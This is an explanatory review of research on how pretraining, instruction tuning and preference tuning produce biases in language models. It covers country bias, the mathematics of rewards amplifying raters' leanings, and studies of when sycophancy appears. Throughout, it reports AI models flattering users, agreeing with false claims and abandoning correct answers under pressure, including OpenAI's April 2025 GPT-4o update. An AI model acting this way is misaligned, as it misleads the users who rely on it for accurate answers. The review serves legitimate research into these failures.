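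The American models Llama 3 and Gemma 4 and the French model Mistral all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. In total, six of the seven models shifted in the direction one might expect from where their developers are based. This count alone is weak evidence, because a result at least this lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time if each direction were equally likely. A test that also used the size of the shifts was significant (p = 0.03), but Qwen was the only model that clearly favoured China after tuning.

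Scores also varied with the language of the prompt. The tuned Mistral model's score for France was −1.46 in English and 0.45 in French. Five of the seven tuned models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, but on average this effect was not detectably larger than in the base models.

Qwen is the strongest case for an origin in tuning. Its base version gave the two permitted answers, A and B, a combined probability of 99.8%, so it was answering in the right format, but it may have chosen a letter without considering the countries. Bladon and Bent averaged over both orders of the countries to remove position bias, so a model that always chose B would appear neutral. They acknowledge that tuning might only have made existing leanings measurable, although they think Qwen's result points towards a new bias.

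Qwen's bias was also smaller when it could write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering. Its log-odds for China fell to 0.84, and it chose China's side about as often as the other side, mainly because it tended to choose B regardless of where China was listed.

### Why origins may differ

Pretraining may mostly create the tendencies that persist across different wordings, with tuning adding ones that depend on the exact prompt. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Olmo 3 7B in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. They gave the model 4,442 prompts with many acceptable answers, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", and sampled 30 answers to each. If one answer dominated, they placed the same choice in 30 everyday situations. They called the preference "deep" if the answer still dominated and "shallow" if it did not.

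| Training stage | Prompts with a deep preference | Prompts with a shallow preference |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After preference tuning and reasoning training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

The instruction-tuned model's preference for the monarch butterfly was deep, because the base model already had it. Its preference for 42 as a random number was shallow, because the base model had always answered 1 and the instruction data included an example in which the assistant picked 42. Vo and colleagues could trace only a few preferences to a specific example like this.

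This could help explain the swap result of Itzhak and colleagues, who averaged most of their bias scores over 200 scenarios and so would mainly have detected tendencies that persist across wordings. It doesn't explain Qwen's preference for China, which persisted across many scenarios and three alternative wordings of the question.

The content of the tuning data may matter more in that case. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two instruction datasets, much as Itzhak and colleagues did, but measured the models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion. These stances followed the instruction data. Of the relevant answers they sampled, 72% were neutral in WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, while 67% were supportive in Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions. Training on WildChat raised the smaller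 Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, compared with 1 point for Alpaca.

Later preference tuning on two common datasets changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances. Google DeepMind similarly reports that most safety-related properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and instruction tuning together.

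Instruction data can easily contain a consistent stance on immigration, because a single answer can express one. The framing effect, however, appears only when someone compares answers to two versions of the same question, so instruction data may do little to change it unless they include such pairs. Pretraining text also contains arguments on every side of a political dispute, and a base model may therefore have no settled view until tuning favours one side.

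Even political views are unlikely to come only from tuning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that the political stances in open models' training data correlated strongly with those in the models' answers. This correlation was already present in most of the base models.

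## How preference tuning can turn raters' leanings into model bias

Preference tuning rewards a model for writing the kind of answer raters choose. If raters prefer answers that are long or agree with the user, the model can learn to write such answers even when they are worse. Most of the theory and data on this concern sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated or implied view even when that makes the answer less accurate.

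### From votes to a reward

A rater sees two answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual basis for reward models, assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that

P(rater prefers y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer wins 73% of votes if it leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. The first answer's score minus the second's is the log-odds that the first wins, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is its probability of winning. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable.

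The formula doesn't record why a rater preferred an answer. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove that votes can show how raters differ in their liking for a feature, but not whether the feature makes answers better or all the raters are equally biased towards it. Collecting more votes from the same kind of rater does not help distinguish these two possibilities.

### From the reward to the tuned model

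The language model then trains to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(tuned model, starting model)

The starting model is usually an instruction-tuned one. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(tuned probability / starting probability) over the tuned model's answers, and is zero if tuning changes nothing. The ideal solution is

tuned probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

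where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the reweighting formula from the discussion of installing and surfacing a bias, except that β there was the strength of the penalty and here is the strength of the pressure towards high rewards. DPO aims at the same solution.

Suppose that a user makes a false claim, and that every answer agreeing with it earns one unit more than every answer correcting it. Tuning then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β):

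| Agreement before tuning | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |

Preference tuning amplifies tendencies the starting model already has. The same raters could make one model noticeably sycophantic and leave another almost unchanged, depending on how often each model agreed with false claims before tuning. As with other interacting stages, the rise in sycophancy can't be divided into percentages due to the raters and to the starting model.

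### When agreement rises

In practice, some agreeing answers earn more than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for how often any feature appears in a model's answers:

change in frequency = Cov(feature, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive if answers with the feature tend to have a larger exp(β × reward) than answers without it. For a feature that is either present or absent, such as agreement, the rule becomes

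change in frequency = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among corrections. With a starting rate of 20% and β = 1, the change is 0.16 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.34 = 0.20, which matches the rise from 20% to 40% in the table. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the change is small unless β is large. At β = 5, for example, a starting rate of 1% rises to 60% in the table.

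Weak pressure raises agreement if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under stronger pressure, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. Suppose all agreeing answers get a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections get 0 and the other 5%, which are brilliant, get 3. Corrections then average only 0.15. If agreement starts at 20%, it rises to 26% at a pressure of β = 1 but falls to 8% at β = 2, because the tuned model has learned to write the brilliant corrections. Similarly, a few very persuasive sycophantic answers can raise agreement even when corrections have the higher average reward.

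### Why a majority of biased votes is not enough

Shapira and colleagues show that the reward can fail to favour agreement even when raters usually vote for it. The average reward depends on the average log-odds that raters choose agreement, so a few comparisons where they are very likely to reject it can outweigh many where they are slightly more likely to choose it.

Suppose that 80% of a model's agreeing answers sound plausible and beat a correction in 70% of votes. The other 20% are absurd and win only 2%. Agreeing answers then win 56% of votes overall. If corrections score 0, the plausible answers score log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 and the absurd ones score log(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89. The average for agreement is

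0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (−3.89) = −0.10

Very light tuning would therefore make agreement slightly less common. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any average win rate short of 100%. But with stronger tuning, at β = 1, the same rewards raise agreement from 20% to 32%, because the tuned model drops the absurd answers and writes more of the plausible ones.

The link between log-odds and reward is exact only if the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the votes. It can't, for example, if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In one constructed case with four answers, the votes favour agreement by 0.32 on average, but the fitted reward is 0.07 higher for correction. Agreement is certain to get the higher average reward only if the leaning in the votes is large compared with the reward model's errors.

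### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

The same analysis leads to a correction. For prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the simple example, where agreement earns one extra unit, λ is 1, which exactly cancels it. In the example with absurd answers, λ is 0 for very light tuning and 0.63 at β = 1. Shapira and colleagues prove that among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is the closest to the ordinary tuned model, so it keeps as much as possible of what tuning taught.

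The penalty restores the starting rate of agreement, so it leaves the earlier sycophancy in place. It also requires a program that can detect during training whether the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees. Users often only imply their beliefs, and a model trained to maximise reward may produce agreeing answers that the program fails to recognise. Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the practical version uses one penalty for all prompts. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it.

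### How often the reward favours agreement

The researchers measured rewards for answers to factual questions that came with some pressure from the user. In one, the user asks whether unused muscle can turn into fat and hesitantly guesses that it can. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human votes.

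On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. The share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes. On the remaining prompts, the corrections had the higher average reward, so preference tuning should make a model less sycophantic there.

To test that prediction, the researchers drew N answers per prompt from a separate instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. This "best-of-N" selection is a simple substitute for tuning, in which a larger N means stronger pressure towards high reward. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, a starting agreement rate of 20% would become 59% with four answers and 97% with sixteen. The real effect was less extreme, but as predicted, agreement rose with N on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others.

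The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user could also have made answers more assertive and encouraging, and a reward model might score such answers higher whether or not they agree with the user. Some prompts also contain no error to correct. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The theorems also rely on idealised assumptions of unlimited votes, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and tuning that reaches the exact optimum for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so what it learns from one can affect its answers to another.

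### Do raters prefer agreement?

The best-known evidence that raters favour answers matching the user's beliefs comes from Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's preference data for 23 features, such as being truthful or assertive. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful answers.

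No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56% chance corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. A leaning this small matters only if the pressure is strong, since it would raise agreement from 20% to 24% at β = 1 but to 46% at β = 5.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction in 95% of cases. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer higher than a correction that explained the error 45% of the time. People usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test severe by using the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts as each sycophantic answer.

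The newest data make raters look less guilty. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far the answers in three sets of human votes endorsed what the user had said:

| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equal | Preferred answer agrees less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
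| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Part of this preference is justified, because users are often right. In the first two datasets, the difference was over 14 points for valid factual claims. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters therefore do not consistently prefer flattery, and their preference depends heavily on who votes and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even justified votes could teach a model a general link between agreement and reward, but they did not train models on these votes to test this.

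Chatbot Arena's high figure fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. They expect the leaning toward agreement to be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as Chatbot Arena's voters do, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will mistake agreement for accuracy. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them is not a proper test of the conjecture.

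### When the rater is a language model

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and these can have stronger leanings than human raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Three commercial models judging the answers preferred the more flattering version in about 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

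The instructions given to such a judge can also introduce a leaning by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading guides for 20 worthy-sounding values. The guide for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with these guides and others with guides for the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the second. The gap had grown steadily during training, from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

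### Length, jargon and a planted preference

Ferrara and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration that raters' leanings can pass to a model, using a feature with no bearing on quality. They signed each answer in a preference dataset with a first name associated with women or men and with black or white people. Sixty simulated raters with built-in preferences for certain names then voted on the answers. Before preference tuning, the models used each group of names about equally often.

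When answers differed only in the name signed to them, those with a name associated with black people won about 67% of raters' votes. Training a small Qwen model on these votes with DPO amplified the preference. The model chose such a name with a probability of 0.99, and a woman's name with a probability of 0.96. When Ferrara and colleagues changed the training so that it could attribute part of each vote to bias, the same votes produced probabilities of only 0.61 and 0.55.

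They also used real votes from 227 people, who favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, to almost the same degree. DPO lengthened the Qwen model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens and those of Llama 3.1 8B from 310 to 378, but barely changed how often either model used formatting. But the rewards implied by the tuned models' probabilities predicted votes better when only one answer had formatting, which suggests the models had absorbed some of that preference too. This is a latent bias with little observed bias. Longer answers are sometimes better, so not all of the extra length is bias.

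A reward model can exaggerate the preferences it learns from raters' choices. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models trained on this dataset disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon, usually by preferring the answer with more of it. The models matched people much more closely on lists, which both liked. With 100 pairs per feature, the exact figures are uncertain.

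A confident tone may earn rewards in the same way, which could contribute to the overconfidence of tuned models.

### Familiar text and less varied answers

Raters also seem to like text that feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (ICML 2026) calls this typicality bias and considers it a central reason why tuned models give such similar answers. The researchers tested the idea on 6,874 pairs of answers, according to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the result, raters tended to favour the answer to which base models assigned a higher probability, even when both answers were equally correct.

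The tuned-model formula shows why this reduces variety. If the reward includes α × log(starting probability), and answers are otherwise equally good, then

tuned probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + αβ)

With αβ = 2, tuning cubes each probability and rescales the results. A model that chooses between four equally good jokes would change like this:

| Joke | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
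| A | 40% | 64% |
| B | 30% | 27% |
| C | 20% | 8% |
| D | 10% | 1% |

The raters in this example favor joke A only because it is familiar. Their preference for the familiar strengthens whichever answer the model was already most likely to give, so earlier training determines the direction of the resulting bias and preference tuning determines its strength. Preference tuning could also strengthen a common reasoning error in this way if raters fail to notice that it is wrong.

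Studies of variety in model output mostly fit this account. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that instruction tuning preserves variety and DPO reduces it. After DPO, repeated answers to the same question all had essentially the same meaning for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuned models can also be too varied, depending on the model and the data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

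### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

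OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

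An invented example shows how adding a new signal can have this effect even when the old one stays the same. Suppose the main signal subtracts one point from an agreeing answer and user ratings add two. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, an agreeing answer scores −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, and tuning at β = 2 lowers the probability of agreement from 20% to 10%. If the main signal has only 60% of the weight, an agreeing answer scores −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, and the same tuning raises the probability from 20% to 27%.

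OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the new reward. Trial users liked the update, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users. Users' approval is poor evidence that a model isn't sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that people in earlier experiments rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and had more trust in the models that gave them.

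OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company did not publish a comparison that separates the effect of the thumbs-up ratings from that of the other changes.

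## At which training stage sycophancy appears

If preference tuning creates sycophancy, base models should not show it. Researchers have tested this more closely for sycophancy than for most other biases, but the studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether it comes from pretraining, instruction tuning or preference tuning. They also used different models and measured different things.

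### Early results on base models

The dispute goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, in which Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models at Anthropic. In each prompt, a user described their background and beliefs, then asked a question about politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models tended to give the answer that matched the user's views, and models without preference tuning did so about as often as models with it. Perez and colleagues thought this was perhaps unsurprising, since internet text contains many conversations between people who think alike.

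The blogger nostalgebraist put the questions about language research to OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy. A model whose answers didn't depend on the user's views would agree with the user about 50% of the time. The base model davinci agreed 53.7% of the time, and davinci-002 (a base model from 2023, not the tuned model mentioned earlier) 53.5%. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) note in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

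Differences in method do not seem to explain the conflict. Anthropic's prompts ended with "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist had left out. Adding it only changed the two figures to 56.7% and 52.6%. Counting how often a model preferred the user's side, instead of averaging its probabilities, also made little difference. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had already trained its "untuned" model to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez said it had not. The companies' base models may simply have learned from different text.

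Preference tuning affected some forms of sycophancy more than others. Sharma and colleagues followed a 52-billion-parameter model from the Perez study through reinforcement learning. The model increasingly adapted its feedback and factual answers to the user's views, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated a user's mistakes.

### Misleading cues in five pairs of models

In their study of misleading cues, Gupta and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of their seven cues was a user's suggested answer. Others included an irrelevant fact pointing to a wrong option, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier reply from the model. They counted a flip when a model chose the right answer without the cue and the cue's wrong answer with it:

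| Model | Flips in base version | Flips in tuned version (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

These are counts, not rates, so a model that initially answered fewer questions correctly had fewer chances to flip. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also report that the share of correct answers that flipped rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning, before any preference tuning.

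Qwen is a clear exception. This may be because its developers used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it, but Gupta and colleagues could not test that explanation.

The weak trace of these biases in the other base models' activations came mostly from one cue, a user's suggested answer. On the same scale as before, where chance is 0.5, this cue added 0.17 to how well the activations predicted the tuned model's flips. Five other cues added only 0.03 on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that pretraining lets a model detect an explicit suggestion, and that tuning increases its influence on the answer.

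They also tried to remove the biases from the tuned models. For each cue, they subtracted a model's average activations when it resisted from its average activations when it flipped, which gave a direction associated with flipping. They then moved the activations away from this direction, limiting the change so that at least 90% of the answers that had resisted the cue stayed correct. This restored the right answer in 7% of flipped cases for Llama and 20% for Qwen, with the other models in between. A random direction restored less than 5%. The directions therefore influence the models' answers, but most flips remained.

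*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for several personas appear early in Olmo 3 7B's pretraining and then stay stable. Sycophancy is one of these personas, according to Yao and colleagues. This does not necessarily contradict the finding of a weak trace, because the researchers found the directions by instructing the model to behave in a certain way, and a base model can learn what flattery looks like without flattering by default.

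### Scores after each training stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after every major training stage. In the first test, users objected to correct answers about mathematics and medicine with increasingly forceful rebuttals, some of them backed by arguments and citations. The second test reused the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues. The third measured social sycophancy, such as validating users' feelings or accepting their assumptions when they ask for advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers:

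| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
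| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The instruction-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned models, and Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mostly in place by the end of instruction tuning.

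The 92% figure understates some changes. A neutral score on the opinion test is 50%, so Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after instruction tuning and 42.0 after preference tuning. Measured this way, only 83% of its final lean was present before preference tuning. The base scores also don't show that SmolLM3's rate of dropping correct answers fell to 24.5% during an intermediate stage before instruction tuning raised it to 53.4%.

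To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues identified an internal direction associated with agreeing with users' opinions and measured how strongly training examples activated it. Instruction and preference examples scored about the same in two of the three model families, and preference examples scored higher in Olmo 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples, and in every family the four highest-scoring datasets were instruction datasets.

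Preference tuning trains a model on the difference between two answers, so volume may be the wrong comparison. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many words like "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of preference tuning in the same model, Olmo 3 7B. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the tested models answered correctly, then had the user object in one of eleven ways. The model dropped its correct answer 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after preference tuning, and the rate stayed about the same through reinforcement learning.

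Human raters cannot be directly responsible for sycophancy, because the answers in about half of Olmo 3's preference data were not judged individually. For that half, its developers used Qwen3-32B to write every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B to write every rejected one, assuming the larger model's answers would be better. Qwen3-32B was also 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

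When Blank and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 on this half of the preference data alone, its sycophancy rate rose to 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so this is the clearest evidence that preference tuning can cause sycophancy.

Only 11 of about 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. The model seems instead to have learned the difference between the two Qwen models from many small differences in their writing. Ordinary instruction tuning on the preferred answers had less than half the effect of preference tuning.

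Tülu 3 shows that the effect of preference tuning depends on the data. The answers in its preference data came from many models, and its rate of dropping correct answers fell slightly during preference tuning. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, preference tuning more than doubled the rate.

### The same push on a firm and a weak belief

Most of these studies count how often a model changes its answer. Yao and colleagues argue that this confuses two quantities: how firmly the model held its answer, and how far the user's claim moved it. They measure firmness as a gap in log-probability and define the push as the amount by which the claim shrinks that gap:

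gap = log P(model's answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap before the claim − gap after it

The suggested answer can only win if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose that a model answers two questions with two options each, and that a user's wrong suggestion produces a push of 2 on both:

| Belief | Probability of right answer before | Gap before | Gap after | Probability of right answer after |
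|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 0.41 | −1.59 | 17% |
| Firm | 95% | 2.94 | 0.94 | 72% |

The model abandons the weak belief and keeps the firm one, although the suggestion moved both by the same amount.

The same confusion can reverse a comparison between a base model and a tuned one. For example, if a base model's gaps on five questions are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 5, a claim that produces a push of 2 changes three answers. If tuning triples the gaps to 1.5, 3, 4.5, 9 and 15 and doubles the push to 4, the claim changes only two answers. The tuned model then looks less sycophantic, even though the claim moves it twice as far.

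*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and the prompt endorsed the wrong answer in various ways. On the same questions, base models changed 23.3% of their correct answers and tuned models changed 16.3%.

Tuned models did better because they favoured the right answer more strongly, with a median gap 10.75 larger than in the matching base models. The effect of pressure, measured against the spread of each model's own gaps, was not detectably different between tuned and base models. In 6 of 23 pairs, however, the tuned version did worse than the base version under the most damaging kind of pressure, and five of those pairs had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

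Yao and colleagues found the same increase in firmness in 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Post-training multiplied the lead of a model's top answer by about 2 to 20, but usually changed accuracy by only a few points. Greater firmness is not always an improvement, because it also makes a model more likely to keep a wrong answer when a user validly corrects it.

### Deferring to a claim and dropping an answer

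Yao and colleagues distinguish two behaviours that are both called sycophancy. Deference means that the model moves towards a claim already in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Capitulation means that the model drops its earlier answer when the user objects. They conclude that deference comes from pretraining and capitulation from post-training.

All the base models tested shifted towards claims in the prompt, and shifted further for some sources than for others. For example, a professor's claim usually had more influence than one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four sets of questions, the same claim had more influence on both the base model and its final tuned version in 196 of 200 cases.

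Much of this effect may come from a tendency to repeat a letter that has just appeared, rather than from trust in the source. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, yet it had 50–100% as much effect as a professor's statement. In base models, the unreliable stranger had about as much influence as this bare mention. Next-token prediction could cause anchoring in the same way.

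Capitulation, by contrast, was more common in the final tuned models than in the base models. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models dropped 20% or less of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of the firmest fifth. The final tuned models dropped more than half of their weakest answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. The comparison includes only three base models because OLMo 2's base version stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

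Suggesting a specific alternative had an even stronger effect. Tuned models followed "I think the answer is B" in 12–52% of cases when it appeared in the original question, but in 61–100% when the user said it in reply to the model's answer. After each stage of tuning, OLMo 2 gave up even its firmest answers every time. A model that treated the objection as evidence should keep firm answers more often than weak ones. The tuned Qwen2.5 did, giving up nearly all of its weakest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

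Capitulation was already present after instruction tuning. In Tülu 3, it was highest at that stage and preference tuning reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

### Following 30 models through training

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) gives the most detailed record of training. Huang and Cai tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages, including 504 from pretraining. In one scenario, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai write the model's first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and the user then disagrees.

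Models often change a verdict even without pressure, so Huang and Cai measure capitulation by subtracting the rate of changed verdicts after a neutral remark from the rate after disagreement. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B changed its verdict about 46% of the time after a neutral remark and 70% after disagreement, giving it a capitulation score of 0.24.

This score rose to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of the next stage, when Olmo's developers added instructions and worked answers to the training text. The score for Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, stayed low until instruction tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave in to users from its earliest available version. From base model to final model, the score typically rose or fell by only about 0.11.

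The overall amount of capitulation was often similar before and after tuning, but the questions that triggered it differed. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier version of a model predicts which scenarios the final model gives in on, beyond what its answers without pressure already predict. On a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction), base models had a median of 0.03, while preference-tuned versions mostly scored 0.78 to 0.97.

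Two models with the same base can therefore have different weaknesses. Hermes 3 and Meta's tuned Llama both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. In one version of the peanut scenario, disagreement raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's model.

This differs from the data-swapping experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, where the pattern across biases followed the base model more than the tuning data. A base model may influence which biases are strong, while tuning determines which questions bring out a particular one. The kind of tuning also matters. When Olmo 3 7B went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the base model was a much better predictor, scoring 0.33 to 0.94.

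### Measurement, kinds of sycophancy and open disagreements

The six studies compare as follows:

| Study | Models | Pressure on the model | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 5 pairs | Misleading cue in the prompt | Many more flips, except in Qwen |
| De Marez and colleagues | 56 models | Wrong answer endorsed in the prompt | Fewer flips, due to greater firmness |
| Blank and colleagues | Mainly Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 | Objection to a correct answer | Preference tuning raises capitulation in Olmo 3 and slightly lowers it in Tülu 3 |
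| Yao and colleagues | 13 versions | Claim in the prompt, or objection afterwards | Deference already in base models, capitulation added by tuning |
| Huang and Cai | 741 versions | Disagreement with a verdict written for the model | Small changes in either direction |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 lineages | Rebuttals, opinions and requests for advice | Fewer dropped answers, more agreement and social sycophancy |

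Some of the findings only seem to conflict because the studies measured different kinds of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found deference to opinions in base models, which does not contradict the finding that capitulation mostly arises later. Yang and colleagues found that tuning made all three models agree more with opinions but drop fewer correct answers, so the same model can become more sycophantic in one way and less in another.

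Other conflicts come from differences in measurement. Yang and colleagues' base models dropped 59–78% of their correct answers, far more than Yao and colleagues' models did. Yang and colleagues used more forceful rebuttals and did not subtract changes that would have happened without pressure. Huang and Cai's base models also gave in often, but the researchers had written the verdicts the models gave up. A model may abandon such a verdict more readily than its own answer.

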